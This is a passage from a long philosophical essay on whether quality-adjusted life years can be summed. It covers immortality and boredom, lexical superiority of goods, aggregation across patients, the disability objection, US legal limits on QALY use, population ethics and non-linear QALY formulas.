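John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that only some pleasures wear out. A man who climbs a mountain just to prove he can has no reason to climb it again. But people want good food, music and sex again after a suitable interval, and a varied life could contain such pleasures indefinitely. Elina is also the only person who doesn't age, so she has watched everyone she loved die, and some of what Williams calls boredom may be grief. There is little evidence on either side, because nobody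 has lived for three hundred years, but Fischer's reply at least makes it doubtful that boredom is inevitable.

Williams's argument concerns what the later years would be like, so even if he is right, it is no objection to adding up years. Suppose a woman's first year has a weight of 1 and every further year is worth 1% less than the one before. Her total will never exceed 100 QALYs, however long she lives. This is still an ordinary sum, and it gives her no reason to sacrifice much for a life of a million years. If Fischer is right, the weights need not fall, and a thousand good years come to 12.5 times as many QALYs as eighty, so anyone who finds that excessive needs an objection other than boredom.

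### Goods that outrank any amount of others

Parfit himself thinks some goods outrank others. In his view, each further year of a drab life adds some good, at least as much as the year before, but no number of such years could be as good as a hundred years of the best things in life.

A single number can't represent this view. If every drab year adds the same positive amount, a long enough drab life will eventually be worth more than the century, which the view denies. Parfit acknowledges the contradiction and concludes that we should stop thinking of goodness as a position on a scale. One could avoid the contradiction by letting drab years add less and less, so that their total approaches a ceiling, but then they no longer count equally.

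The main argument against the view that some goods outrank others uses a chain of small steps. It starts with a life of eighty years in full health. A life of a hundred years at a quality weight of 0.9 is a little worse in each year but a quarter longer, and most people would probably choose it. The next step makes the same proportional changes, giving 125 years at 0.81, and anyone who accepted the first step would find it hard to object to this one. After 44 such steps, the life lasts about 1.5 million years at a weight just below 0.01. If every step is an improvement, this very long, drab life is better than the eighty healthy years.

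Anyone who disagrees must find a step that is not an improvement. They might object that a quarter is sometimes too little extra time, but that a larger increase would be enough. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz proved in *Millian Superiorities* (2005) that this does not solve the problem. Suppose that for any life, a long enough life at the next level of quality down is at least as good. Then some length of life at 0.9 is at least as good as the eighty healthy years, some length at 0.81 is at least as good as that, and so on down to a drab life that is at least as good as the eighty healthy years. So if no drab life can be that good, the chain must contain two neighbouring levels where some length of life at the higher level is better than any length at the lower one.

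That is a serious drawback. It might mean, for example, that two hundred years at a quality of 0.5 are better than a billion years at 0.45. It is hard to think of anything a person could lose between 0.5 and 0.45 that would matter so much.

The proof assumes that for any two lives, either one is better or they are exactly equal, and that we can carry these comparisons along the chain. Parfit rejects this assumption, holding that when two things differ greatly in kind, neither may be better even though they aren't exactly equal. Being a doctor might be neither better nor worse for you than being a fairly successful writer, or than being a slightly more successful one. The two writing careers still aren't equally good, because more success is plainly better. Similarly, several steps in the chain may lead to a life that is neither better nor worse than the one before. The eighty healthy years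 can then be better than the drab life without a sharp break at any step.

This makes the view easier to believe, but Parfit must still say that at some steps no amount of extra time would make a life of slightly lower quality the better one. This is more plausible if those steps involve the loss of something like friendship or music than if everything good becomes a little fainter. He must also give up QALY totals, because any two totals are either equal or differ by a precise amount. He thinks it absurd that five minutes of ecstasy could be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement.

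Kraut holds that the good in a life accumulates over time without losing value as it does, but that there are two orders of value and no amount of the lower can match the higher. This suggests keeping two totals for each life. But if the higher total always takes priority, even one more minute of the higher good is worth more than a thousand years of the lower. Since almost any choice might affect the higher total slightly, the lower total would hardly ever make a difference. We could weaken the rule so that only a large amount of the higher good takes priority, but then we would again have to say where in the chain the priority begins.

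### A day of agony

Long, mild discomfort raises the same problem as a long drab life. Suppose a slight itch lowers the weight of a day from 1 to 0.99. The worst health state in the UK table has a weight of −0.594, so a day in it loses 1.594 days of full health, as much as about 159 days of the itch. Measured by total QALYs, a day with extreme problems on all five dimensions of health is therefore better than six months with a slight itch.

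The table's weight for agony seems too high, and lowering it would reduce the problem but not remove it. One answer in the UK survey could have produced a weight of −39, which would make a day of agony as bad as about eleven years of itching. But at any weight, some number of years with an itch will be worse than the day of agony. People who would choose the itch however long it lasted must therefore reject the claim that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years.

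A chain of small steps leads from the agony to the itch, just as one led from good lives to drab ones. Each step makes the pain slightly milder and much longer, and each seems to make things worse. We could block the chain by setting a lower limit on value, but Parfit, writing about suffering spread over many people, objects to such a limit for much the same reason as Beckstead and Thomas.

Parfit is willing to say that one ordeal can be twice as bad as another if the pain is equally intense and lasts twice as long. When ordeals differ greatly in both intensity and length, he thinks there is no scale on which to compare them. So he accepts multiplying a given pain by its duration but objects to the quality weight, which sets how long an itch must last to be as bad as a given period of agony.

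Jonathan Leighton reaches a similar view in *From Ethics to Action* (2023), a chapter from a book on preventing suffering. He argues that no single measure can properly combine mild, moderate and severe suffering. He says existing disability weights hardly convey how bad a disease is if it causes terrible pain but leaves the patient able to function most of the time. Alongside a general count of years with suffering, he proposes separate counts of years with severe suffering (about 7 out of 10 or more) and days with extreme suffering (about 9 or more). Counting days would make even short periods of agony visible.

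Leighton wants these counts to draw attention to the worst suffering, and does not intend a major shift of resources away from patients with moderate pain. A funding committee could weigh the figures by judgement, but someone who wants a quantity to maximise has to decide how many years of moderate pain are as bad as one day of agony. Any fixed answer puts both kinds of pain back on a single scale. If preventing days of agony always comes first instead, nothing can be spent on moderate pain as long as more spending could prevent even one such day.

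## Is a QALY worth the same whoever receives it?

Suppose forty patients will all die this week without treatment. A hospital can either give one of them forty more years in full health or give all of them one more year each in full health. Both plans produce 40 QALYs, so they rank equally by total QALYs. Many people firmly prefer one plan, but they disagree about which.

### An argument for adding

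The best-known argument for adding up different people's QALYs is Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which Bleichrodt adapted for health programmes. Its assumptions are easier to judge when we apply them to Ruth.

Under a third plan, the hospital draws one of the forty names at random and gives that patient forty years. Each patient has a 1 in 40 chance of forty years, or one expected QALY. If they are all risk neutral about QALYs, each is indifferent between the draw and one year for certain. The theorem assumes that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, so the draw must be exactly as good as giving everyone a year.

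The theorem also assumes that it doesn't matter who receives which amount, so every possible result of the draw is as good as forty years for Ruth. Finally, the theorem assumes that society's preferences obey expected utility theory, which implies that a gamble whose possible results are all equally good is as good as any one of them. So the draw is as good as forty years for Ruth. The draw is also as good as a year for everyone, so the hospital's two original plans are equally good.

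This argument holds only if patients are risk neutral, and most people are not. If all forty were like Amanda, who maximises the expected square root of her QALYs, the draw would give each of them an expected utility of √40 ÷ 40, or about 0.16, compared with 1 for a certain year. They would all choose the certain year, and the draw would match it only if the prize were 1,600 years. The theorem supports adding up people's utilities, which equal their QALYs only if they are risk neutral.

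Someone who cares about fairness can reject the last step, as with the coin toss between Ann and Bob, because the draw gives all forty patients a chance. Broome agrees that expected utility theory is controversial when a decision affects several people, because it cannot assign value to an equal distribution of risk.

He reaches the sum without using gambles. As a first approach, he adopts the utilitarian principle that the goodness of an action is the total good of the people it affects. On this principle, sharing the same total more evenly never makes an outcome better. He treats equality as part of fairness, which he weighs separately.

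### Lives or life years?

The philosopher John Harris thinks counting years is the wrong way to treat people equally. He wrote in 1987 that "each life counts for one and that is why more count for more." He would save the most lives rather than the most life years, so he would presumably choose a year for each of the forty.

Chappell (2015), in *Against "Saving Lives"*, argues that Harris confuses the worth of a person with the worth of a longer life to that person. In his example, a hospital has enough of a rare drug to save either Alice, who would then live for twenty years, or both Brian and Cody, who would each live for five. Harris admits that saving a life only means postponing death. If we choose Brian and Cody because there are two of them, Alice loses twenty years so that they can have ten between them. Chappell takes equal concern to mean giving equal weight to equal interests.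 He borrows an example from Ronald Dworkin that Harris quotes with approval. If one child is dying of a disease that makes another uncomfortable, a parent does not show equal concern by tossing a coin for the last dose of medicine.

But Chappell thinks that some ways of distributing the same number of years are better than others. Five more years for each of six patients seem better than six more years for each of five, although both total thirty. One year for each of thirty patients may well do less good than five years for each of six. A single second for each of a billion people adds up to more than thirty years, yet few of us would choose it. He suggests that many of the best things in life take several years to achieve, so five years can transform a life in a way that one year usually can't, and a sixth year may add little.

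Ruth's forty years would then probably do more good than forty separate years, except perhaps when death comes without warning. Someone who suddenly learns she is dying may badly need a few months to put her affairs in order. Chappell thinks giving many people this time could be better than giving one of them decades while the others die at once.

Chappell's explanation fits the cases well but conflicts with the QALY formula. If a fifth year is worth more because four others come before it, the value of a year depends on the years around it, and additive separability fails. He can still call QALYs the best available measure of medical benefit, as he does, because the best available measure may be rough.

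### Priority to the worse off

A benefit may also matter more when it goes to someone who is worse off. This view, called prioritarianism, doesn't always favour helping more people. If Ruth and the other patients are all twenty, it favours a year for each, because one extra year would make Ruth better off than the others. If she is twenty and the others are eighty, it favours giving her the forty years. Chappell similarly thinks it would be perverse to give nine very elderly patients a year each rather than give a young adult ten.

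Surveys suggest that many people want some priority of this kind. Dolan, Shaw and colleagues (2005), in *QALY maximisation and people's preferences*, reviewed 64 empirical studies from 2001 or earlier. They examined whether people value health gains in proportion to their size, and whether people care about the patients' ages and other characteristics, how unequal the patients' health already is, and how many patients share a fixed gain. On the whole, people's answers did not fit QALY maximisation.

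In one study, respondents valued an improvement from 0.2 to 0.4 as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8, although the second produces twice as many QALYs. In another, researchers described a society in which the highest social class lives to 80 on average and the lowest to 75. The median respondent considered this as good as a society with averages of 78 and 75.5. These answers imply that a small gain for the lowest class is worth about seven times as much as the same gain for the highest. But when the researchers described the groups as women and men, the median respondent did not want to favour men, who have shorter lives. People apparently care about the reason for an inequality as well as its size.

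Most of the studies found that people give less weight to the old. In one, saving a 20-year-old counted as much as saving seven people aged 60, and in another, saving a 30-year-old counted as much as saving 35 people aged 70. A 30-year-old has more years to gain, but far fewer than 35 times as many. Alan Williams, who co-wrote the review, had proposed a "fair innings" argument for giving the old less weight. He argued that everyone is entitled to a certain amount of quality-adjusted life, that people who get less have been cheated, and that those who get more are living on borrowed time. Harris maintains that nobody can tell who has had a fair innings without a detailed life history.

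People also care how many patients share a fixed gain. In one study, half the respondents preferred a large increase in life expectancy for a few people, while about a fifth preferred a small increase for many. In another, participants on average preferred to spread the benefits, but only if each patient gained more than nine years. Both results suggest that many respondents would give Ruth her forty years, and both fit Chappell's suggestion that very short extensions achieve little.

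These studies are too weak to supply exact weights. Dolan and colleagues did not grade the studies' quality, and they note that most used fairly small samples. Researchers usually asked about one consideration at a time, so their results can't show how people would weigh age against severity. Respondents may also have favoured the young because they expected young people to benefit for longer, and QALY maximisation already favours them for that reason. Some preferences disappeared when people understood the question better. One researcher first found that people wanted to give priority to the most severely ill, but only 6% still did after he explained the consequences of that choice.

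Doctor and Lakdawalla (2024), in *How To Advance The Debate Over QALYs*, cite more recent evidence that people favour long shots when they are very sick and safe bets when they are healthy. The evidence comes from cancer patients and from a representative sample of Americans making hypothetical choices. They also say that sicker patients will pay more for a small gain in health, and conclude that a QALY is worth more to a sick person than to a healthy one.

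The evidence on gambling does not support that conclusion very well. Under expected utility theory, someone who prefers a long shot to a certain gain equal to its average payoff values a large improvement more than in proportion to its size, which is the opposite of the diminishing returns that Doctor and Lakdawalla appeal to. Lakdawalla also discloses income from several drug companies, which could profit if health services placed a higher value on treating severe illness. In any case, how a patient gambles with her own health doesn't settle how much priority she should have over someone else.

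### The disability objection

Suppose two people need the same life-saving treatment, and each would live ten more years with it. One would be in full health, while the other has a permanent disability with a quality weight of 0.6. Saving the first gains 10 QALYs and saving the second gains 6. If only one can have the treatment, maximising QALYs means treating the person without the disability.

Harris called this double jeopardy, because the disabled person has already suffered one misfortune and the health service then imposes another because of it. He thought choosing between patients by their quality of life or life expectancy was as unjustified as choosing by race or gender. The National Council on Disability, which advises the US government, has also objected that QALYs place a lower value on extending the lives of people with chronic illnesses and disabilities.

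Chappell replies that QALYs measure how much a treatment would benefit each patient, not how much the patient matters. They do not always disadvantage disabled people. If a treatment leaves everyone in full health, the patients who started in the worst health gain the most. QALYs can also favour cataract surgery over an expensive drug that briefly extends the life of a terminally ill patient who is otherwise able-bodied. Chappell concedes that the weights may exaggerate how bad some disabilities are, but he regards that as an error in applying the method. If living with a disability were never worse than living without one, it would be hard to explain why we try to prevent disabilities.

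The weights may contain a serious error. DREDF, an American disability rights group, argues in *Pharmaceutical Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that the public undervalues life with a disability and that the weights reflect this prejudice. In *The QALY is ableist*, Schneider (2020) describes a Swedish study that asked about 45,000 people to value their own current health. The value set estimated from their answers put the worst EQ-5D state at 0.340, compared with −0.594 from the UK public's answers.

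Using patients' own valuations would make extending their lives count for more but curing them count for less, because with a single weight, raising the value of living with a disability lowers the value of removing it. Curing someone in the worst state gains 1.594 QALYs a year with the UK weight and at most 0.66 with the Swedish one.

Schneider's main concern is with health states weighted below zero, where a year of someone's life counts as a loss. He imagines a woman whose health has a weight of −0.1. She will live for ten years without treatment, and a free treatment would give her ten more in the same condition, taking her total from −1 QALY to −2. If a QALY is valued at £20,000, the usual calculation would recommend the treatment only if it saved the health service more than £20,000, even if she enjoys her life and badly wants to go on living. Schneider asks who would lose anything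 if she lived the extra ten years.

In the UK table, 84 of the 243 health states have negative weights, and Schneider estimates that about one in twenty adults in England lives in one of them. These weights also affect other people with the same disease by lowering the group's average. Suppose three patients have weights of −0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.167. At £20,000 per QALY, the health service would pay about £3,333 to extend one patient's life by a year. Raising the negative weight to zero would increase this to £4,000.

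Schneider accepts that society may refuse an expensive treatment because the money would do more good elsewhere, but he insists that society should never count a longer life as a loss unless the person herself does. He argues, in part, that anyone who chooses a life-extending treatment shows that her life is worth living. That doesn't always follow, because someone may accept years of misery for the sake of her children. But the example of the free treatment doesn't depend on this argument, and it seems wrong to deny the patient a treatment she wants when it costs nobody anything.

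A rule that no year may count below zero would treat extending a life by ten years of agony as no worse than extending it by ten minutes of agony. Health services can let most patients decide whether to accept life-extending treatment, but infants and unconscious people can't refuse it, so somebody else has to judge whether a longer life would be good for them.

Some campaigners prefer to count every added year of life equally, whatever the patient's health. The disabled patient in the first example would then gain as much as the healthy one. But eleven years in the worst possible health would also count for more than ten in full health.

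In one of the studies in the 2005 review, respondents considered it equally important to save people who already had paraplegia and people who would return to perfect health. They considered it less important to save people who would develop paraplegia afterwards. Both groups with paraplegia may gain the same number of years in the same health, so no quality weight on those years can express this view.

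### Restrictions in US law

This objection has influenced the law in the United States. Under a rule introduced by the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds comparisons of treatments, may not use a cost per QALY as a threshold for what is cost-effective or recommended. The same subsection of the U.S. Code forbids the health secretary to use such a threshold for coverage or payment in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. AAFA (2023), an asthma and allergy charity, quotes the subsection in a comment to the government. The ban on the institute was still in the code's title on *The Public Health and Welfare* in 2026.

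The law also bars Medicare from using the results of comparative research in a way that treats extending an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person's life as less valuable than extending someone else's, according to a letter from the National Council on Disability (2021). The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 uses similar wording for drug price negotiations.

*Value assessment methods*, a 2024 regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars organisations that receive money from the federal health department from denying disabled people a service, or giving them unequal access to it, by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. When the rule was still a proposal, the consumer group Families USA (2024) pointed out that it applied only to methods that discount longer life for disabled people.

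Analysts can still legally calculate QALYs, because the restrictions mainly concern cost thresholds and the value of extending life. They can, for example, use quality weights to measure how far a treatment relieves pain or restores movement. In February 2024 the U.S. House of Representatives voted for a broader ban covering federal health programmes. Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House* reported that the vote followed party lines and that the bill was unlikely to pass the Senate, and the bill did not become law. A 2025 House bill, H.R. 3864, would stop federal agencies and states from using QALYs and similar measures in coverage and payment decisions under federal health programmes.

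### Is full health equally good for everyone?

Adding up QALYs across people also assumes that a QALY is equally good for each of them. Broome accepts this for the bottom of the scale, because a weight of zero means the year is not good for the person at all. But he calls it "just false" for the top, where a person is in full health. Health is only one part of a life. One healthy person may have close friends and work she enjoys, while another is lonely and miserable, yet a year of either life counts as one QALY.

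A more accurate measure would have disturbing consequences. If a hospital could save only one of these two people, and each would live equally long, it would do more good by saving the happy one. Using this measure as a value target would therefore direct life-saving treatment towards people whose lives were already going well.

The health economist George Torrance recommends the common scale because it counts each individual's health equally. This reason supports the scale as a fair way to treat people, not as a measure of how much good they receive. Broome doubts that the scale is even fair, because restoring an old person to health gains fewer QALYs than restoring a young one.

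Franklin (2016), in *Calibrating QALYs to Respect Equality of Persons*, openly builds equality into the scale. He defines full quality of life as the best health a particular person can achieve within the available budget. If a paralysed man can reach at most 0.6 on the ordinary scale, a year at that level counts as 1 for him, so his life counts for as much as anyone else's. But if an affordable cure appears, his best achievable health rises to 1, and a year of paralysis falls back to 0.6 although nothing about that year has changed. Franklin acknowledges that his scale can shift dramatically in this way. That may be acceptable in a rule for allocating treatment, but it would be very odd in a measure of how good someone's life is.

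### People who would not otherwise exist

Ruth and the other patients already exist, but medical decisions also affect who will exist in future. If doctors save a five-year-old girl, she may later have children and grandchildren, whose lives could contain many more QALYs than she gains herself. Broome considers this the most serious difficulty for QALYs, and he sees no solution.

Analysts traditionally leave out the QALYs of people whom a decision brings into existence. The value of saving a life can then depend heavily on when a person begins to exist. One study gave a high value to saving premature babies, because each gains a whole lifetime. If a foetus is not yet a person, the traditional approach gives no value to saving it, although the same lifetime is at stake. Broome thinks it wrong to attach so much importance to such a vague boundary.

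The philosopher Jan Narveson offered a reason for leaving new people out. He argued that a benefit must be a benefit to somebody, and that creating a person does not benefit her, even if her life is good. This suggests that we should compare two actions only by how good they are for the people who will exist either way. Broome objects that this rule can rank action A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is a contradiction.

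To see how, suppose a couple will have two of three possible children. Whichever child they have first will live eighty healthy years, and the second will live forty. They are choosing between three plans.

| | Lily | Max | Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 40 years | 80 years | Never exists |
| Plan B | Never exists | 40 years | 80 years |
| Plan C | 80 years | Never exists | 40 years |

Max is the only child who exists under both A and B, and he lives longer under A, so A is better than B. By the same reasoning, B is better than C because of Nora, the only child who exists under both. But C is better than A because of Lily, the only child who exists under both of those.

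We could avoid this contradiction by counting only people who are already alive. The three plans would then rank equally if they are equally good for the parents. But we would also have to ignore the negative QALYs of a child who would live only in agony, so this rule would give the couple no reason on her account to avoid conceiving her.

The alternative is to count everybody's QALYs, including those of people we create. Broome had never seen anyone recommend this for medical decisions, but a contributor to an online discussion proposed total QALYs as a rough measure for total utilitarians, who want the sum of everyone's wellbeing to be as large as possible. The contributor argued that life expectancy, income per head and reported happiness are all averages, so they don't reflect the value that total utilitarians place on additional good lives. Even a crude total might therefore suit total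 utilitarians better than the goals most donors and charities pursue.

Such a total leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of people with excellent lives, a sufficiently large population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Ten billion people who each live for eighty years in full health have 800 billion QALYs. Eighty years at a weight of 0.01 is 0.8 QALYs, so slightly more than a trillion such lives would have a larger total. Another contributor raised this problem and took the proposal to imply that nothing is wrong with the conclusion.

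Counting new people also changes more ordinary decisions. Suppose that without a health programme, each family has six children, of whom two die in infancy and four live to sixty in full health. With it, each family has three children, who all live to sixty in full health. The programme ends infant deaths but reduces the children's total QALYs per family from about 240 to 180. Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether real public health programmes reduce population growth. Someone maximising total QALYs would need to know whether they do before deciding to support them, whereas most donors would be glad to prevent the deaths either way.

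Maximising the average number of QALYs per person would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but the average would rise if people with below-average lives had never existed. We could instead count new lives at perhaps a tenth of the usual rate. Saving a child would then count for much more than creating one, as most people believe it should. But enough barely worthwhile new lives could still outweigh any number of excellent existing ones, because the reduced rate only increases the number required.

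The essay *Puzzles for Everyone* argues that every view about creating people has unwelcome implications, so having one does not refute total utilitarianism. That is a reasonable defence of a moral theory, because someone can accept a theory as the least bad option while still having doubts. But a health service that maximised total QALYs would have to act on the theory. It would have to compare the cost of gaining a QALY by treating patients with the cost of gaining one by encouraging births, and if encouraging births were cheaper, it would have to take money away from its patients.

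## Can a non-linear version of the QALY meet the objection?

Someone who doubts that eighty healthy years are twice as good as forty can keep the quality weights and replace the straight line with a curve on which each further year adds less value. Health economists have used such curves since the 1970s. Different curves drop different linear assumptions, and they can support opposite conclusions about whom to treat.

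### Discounted years

The commonest curve comes from discounting. At a rate of 3%, a year that begins *n* years from now counts for 1/1.03ⁿ of a year that begins today:

value = w₁ + w₂/1.03 + w₃/1.03² + …

Here w₁ is the quality weight of the coming year, w₂ that of the year after, and so on. Twenty healthy years come to 15.3 and forty to 23.8, so doubling the years multiplies the value by about 1.55. Even an endless healthy life would total only 34.3. The formula doesn't count every year of a life equally, but it still multiplies each year by a weight and adds up the results.

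The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER 2025), which assesses whether new drugs in the United States are worth their prices, discounts both costs and health at 3% a year. But the discount on a year of life depends on when that year comes, not on how long the person has already lived. Suppose a treatment today would let a woman of 20 live to 80 instead of 60. Her extra years begin in forty years' time, so they count as 4.7 years after discounting. If a man of 60 would die now without treatment and live to 80 with it, his extra years count as 15.3. Both gain the years from age 60 to 80, but his count for more than three times as much as hers.

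Discounting may also count time preference twice. Bleichrodt (1995), in *QALYs and HYEs*, notes that when interviewers ask someone about a health state lasting the rest of her life, her answer already reflects how much she cares about distant years. He also doubts that discounting can capture the extra importance people give to health in childhood and early parenthood, because it always favours the nearest years.

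### Powers and exponentials

The power formula, which Craig and colleagues used, raises the length of life *T* to a power:

value = w × Tʳ

With *r* between 0 and 1, it drops risk neutrality but keeps constant proportional trade-off. The exponential form drops both:

value = w × (1 − e⁻ᵃᵀ)

where the positive number *a* sets how quickly the curve flattens. Apart from the size of the unit, this is the curve that discounting produces when the rate applies continuously. Miyamoto notes that Pauker used exponential curves in a 1976 analysis of coronary artery surgery.

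The two forms imply different preferences over gambles. Suppose a woman is indifferent between five years for certain and an even chance of twenty years or immediate death. If her values follow a power function, multiplying every length by the same number preserves her indifference, so she must also be indifferent between ten years for certain and an even chance of forty years or immediate death. If they follow an exponential function, adding the same number of years to every outcome preserves it, so she must be indifferent between fifteen years for certain and an even chance of thirty years or ten. Neither pattern is obviously more reasonable.

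The forms lead to different choices for very long lives, because only the exponential has an upper limit. Amanda, who has a square-root utility function, would accept all 50,000 of the devil's swaps. Someone with an exponential utility function and *a* = 0.03 would stop at the ticket for a thousand years.

Both formulas assume constant health. Miyamoto extends them to changing health by multiplying the value the curve gives each stretch of time by the weight for that stretch. With a square-root curve, the first ten years are worth 3.16 and the next ten 1.31. Ten years at 0.4 followed by ten at 0.8 come to 2.31, while the same decades in reverse order come to 3.05. The declining life counts for about a third more, although most people in Velleman's position would prefer the life that improves.

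One could instead add up the QALYs first and take the square root of the total, as Amanda does. Both lives contain 12 QALYs, so both would score 3.46. One therefore has to choose both an exponent and what to apply it to. Choosing the exponent is already hard, since the estimates by Craig and colleagues ran from about 0.4 to 0.65.

Miyamoto describes a more flexible version in which each health state has its own exponent. This version no longer treats health and time as separate factors, but it still can't represent the preferences of someone who would welcome one year in a terrible state but dread ten.

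### The healthy-years equivalent

In 1989 Mehrez and Gafni proposed valuing a whole course of life at once. To find its healthy-years equivalent, describe the course to the person who would live it and ask how many years in full health, followed by death, would be just as good:

U(*H* years in full health) = U(the whole course of life)

The answer, *H*, can reflect the order of good and bad years, or a limit on how long someone can bear a health state. The man in the earlier example wanted to live five more years in an almost intolerable state, to see his son graduate, but not ten. He might find the five years as good as three healthy ones and the ten as good as only one, and no fixed quality weight can represent both answers.

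People answer much the same question in a time trade-off, and Bleichrodt accepts that the two methods should produce the same number of healthy years. With a time trade-off, analysts then divide that number by the length of the life and use the resulting weight for other lengths as well, whereas they use a healthy-years equivalent only for the life the person was asked about.

The method therefore drops additive separability and constant proportional trade-off. It still assumes that people always want more healthy years and that their preferences about health don't depend on the rest of their lives. Bleichrodt cites a study that casts doubt on the second assumption, because the chemical workers in it valued extra wealth less when their health was worse.

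Its main drawback is the number of valuations it requires. A value set for the three-level EQ-5D has 243 values, one for each health state. But if a life has ten periods and any of these states can occur in each, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible courses of life, and each must be valued separately. Mehrez and Gafni suggested an approximation, but Bleichrodt points out that anyone who uses it can no longer claim to represent people's preferences fully.

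He proposes a compromise that multiplies periods instead of adding them, and it needs only one more question. Suppose a patient may have two decades left, and finds one healthy decade followed by death as good as a 60% chance of two healthy decades, against immediate death. The value of two decades with weights w₁ and w₂ is then

1.8 × [1 − (1 − w₁/3)(1 − w₂/3)]

One decade at 1 and one at 0.2 have a combined value of 0.68, while an even chance of two decades at 1 or two at 0.2 has an expected value of 0.62. Someone with these values therefore prefers the guarantee of one good decade, whereas someone who maximises expected QALYs is indifferent. Bleichrodt's formula still requires that a person's attitude to gambles about their health in one decade not depend on their health in the other.

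Healthy-years equivalents handle changing health better than any weight does, but they don't answer the original objection. A life of eighty healthy years has an equivalent of eighty, and a life of forty has an equivalent of forty. Bleichrodt stresses that this number ranks lives and is not itself a utility. We would still need a curve relating healthy years to value to decide whether eighty are twice as good as forty.

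### From when do the years count?

The value a non-linear QALY gives to extra years depends on when counting starts, which makes no difference in the linear version. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old will both die today without treatment, and treatment would give each of them twenty more healthy years. If value is the square root of years counted from birth, the younger patient gains √40 − √20, or 1.85, and the older gains √80 − √60, or 1.20. If years are counted from today, both gain √20, or 4.47.

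Counting years from birth suits the fair innings argument, but counting from now is closer to how people think about their own futures. Respondents also count from now when an interviewer offers them ten or twenty more years, so it is unclear whether an exponent estimated from their answers applies to years since birth.

The starting point can reverse a decision, such as the hospital's choice between giving Ruth forty healthy years and giving one year each to all forty patients, Ruth included.

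| Square root of years | Forty years for Ruth | One year for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| Counted from now | 6.3 | 40 |
| Counted from birth, all aged 20 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Counted from birth, Ruth aged 20 and the others 80 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Counting from now favours spreading the years so strongly because the square-root curve is extremely steep near zero. In Chappell's example, a billion people each gain one second. In plain life years, the seconds add up to about 32, less than Ruth's 40. On the square-root scale they come to about 178,000, compared with her 6.3, so a curve meant to correct the QALY makes one of its least plausible implications thousands of times worse.

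The exponential form avoids part of the problem. Moving the starting point multiplies the value of all a person's future years by the same factor, so her own choices stay the same, but the factor depends on her age. At a discount rate of 3% a year, counting from birth makes a 60-year-old's future years count for about 30% as much as a 20-year-old's.

Measurement is also harder when life years are counted from birth. Bleichrodt notes that if every full life is to count equally, adults must either value years they have already lived or imagine living to extreme ages. People's attitudes to risk depend heavily on their reference point, so their answers to such unrealistic questions may be unrepresentative.

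### Axioms for a whole society

So far the curve has described one person's life, but a policymaker may also want one in order to give more to people who have less. Hansen, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal (2024), in *Productivity and quality-adjusted life years*, work out which principles permit this and which rule it out. They describe each person by health, productivity and lifespan, and ask how a policymaker should rank populations.

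They begin with principles they regard as largely technical and uncontroversial. According to these principles, it doesn't matter who has which life, and people unaffected by a choice don't influence the ranking. Small changes in lifespan or productivity make small differences. A person's health makes no difference if she has no time to live. Full health is at least as good as any other state, more years in full health and at full productivity are always better, and every life is at least as good as having no time at all.

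These principles imply that the policymaker must convert each life into an equivalent number of healthy, productive years, apply some increasing function *g* to that number, and add up the results. The function may be linear or non-linear.

To make it straight, Hansen and colleagues add the principle that extra years are interchangeable between people in full health and at full productivity. If Ann has ten years left and Bob has forty, giving five more to Ann is exactly as good as giving them to Bob, so

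g(15) − g(10) = g(45) − g(40)

Since the same must hold for all lengths of life, equal additions always add equal value, so the value function must be linear and total value is a plain sum of equivalent years. If extra years are also interchangeable between any two fully productive people in the same state of health, and productivity itself makes no difference, the policymaker must add up ordinary QALYs.

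The proof is valid, but few opponents of the plain sum will accept its crucial premise. Anyone who thinks Ann has a stronger claim than Bob will reject that premise immediately.

*Integrating equity and productivity in health evaluation* (Hansen, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal, 2026) replaces it with a principle that favours Ann. If she and Bob are both healthy and fully productive, moving some of his years to her is an improvement, as long as she doesn't end up with more than he has. Changing their lifespans from 10 and 40 years to 15 and 35 therefore improves the outcome, which requires *g* to be concave.

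They then add time scale independence, under which multiplying everyone's lifespan by the same number never changes the ranking. Together with the other principles, this gives

total = q₁T₁ʳ + q₂T₂ʳ + … + qₙTₙʳ

where each person's lifespan *T* has a weight *q* that depends on her health and productivity, and *r* is between 0 and 1. If productivity makes no difference, *q* depends only on health.

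Hansen and colleagues argue for time scale independence on the grounds that changing the unit from years to months should not affect our judgements. That is true, but their axiom also applies when people actually live twelve times as long. Someone could think the gap between five years and ten matters more than the gap between fifty and a hundred, whatever unit we use. An exponential curve can express this view, but the axiom rules out such a curve.

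The axioms also don't fix the exponent. In an example from the 2026 paper, two populations differ only in the lives of three people. In one, they live 5, 5 and 20 years in full health. In the other, they each live ten years with a slight health problem, weighted at 0.95. The healthy group ranks higher when the exponent is at least 0.68, because its quality-adjusted total is larger. It also ranks higher when the exponent is at most 0.32, because length then counts for little and its better health decides the ranking. Between those values, the other group ranks higher because its lifespans are equal. A policymaker who is unsure of the exponent therefore can't assume that more concern for equality will always favour the more equal group.

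Survey evidence does not help much. Hansen and colleagues cite a study by Robson and colleagues that measured people's aversion to unequal health. The power formula allows only aversion values between 0 and 1, but the median was 3.17, and fewer than 19% of respondents fell within the formula's range. At 3.17, a small gain for someone with 40 QALYs counts about nine times as much as the same gain for someone with 80. The formula can't represent this much aversion because the exponent would be negative, which leaves the value of a lifespan of zero undefined.

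In the 2026 paper, lifespan means the time people have left. With a square root, an extra moment therefore counts about seven times as much for a woman of 90 with a week to live as for a child with a year. The policymaker would give priority to people who are close to death, whether or not they have had short lives. The axioms also exclude health states worse than death, so they don't determine how to count years of agony.

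### Diminishing returns to quality

All these formulas treat value as non-linear in time. Generalised risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE), which Lakdawalla developed with the economist Charles Phelps, treats it as non-linear in quality of life instead. It assumes that improvements in quality of life have diminishing returns, so a small improvement does more good for someone in poor health.

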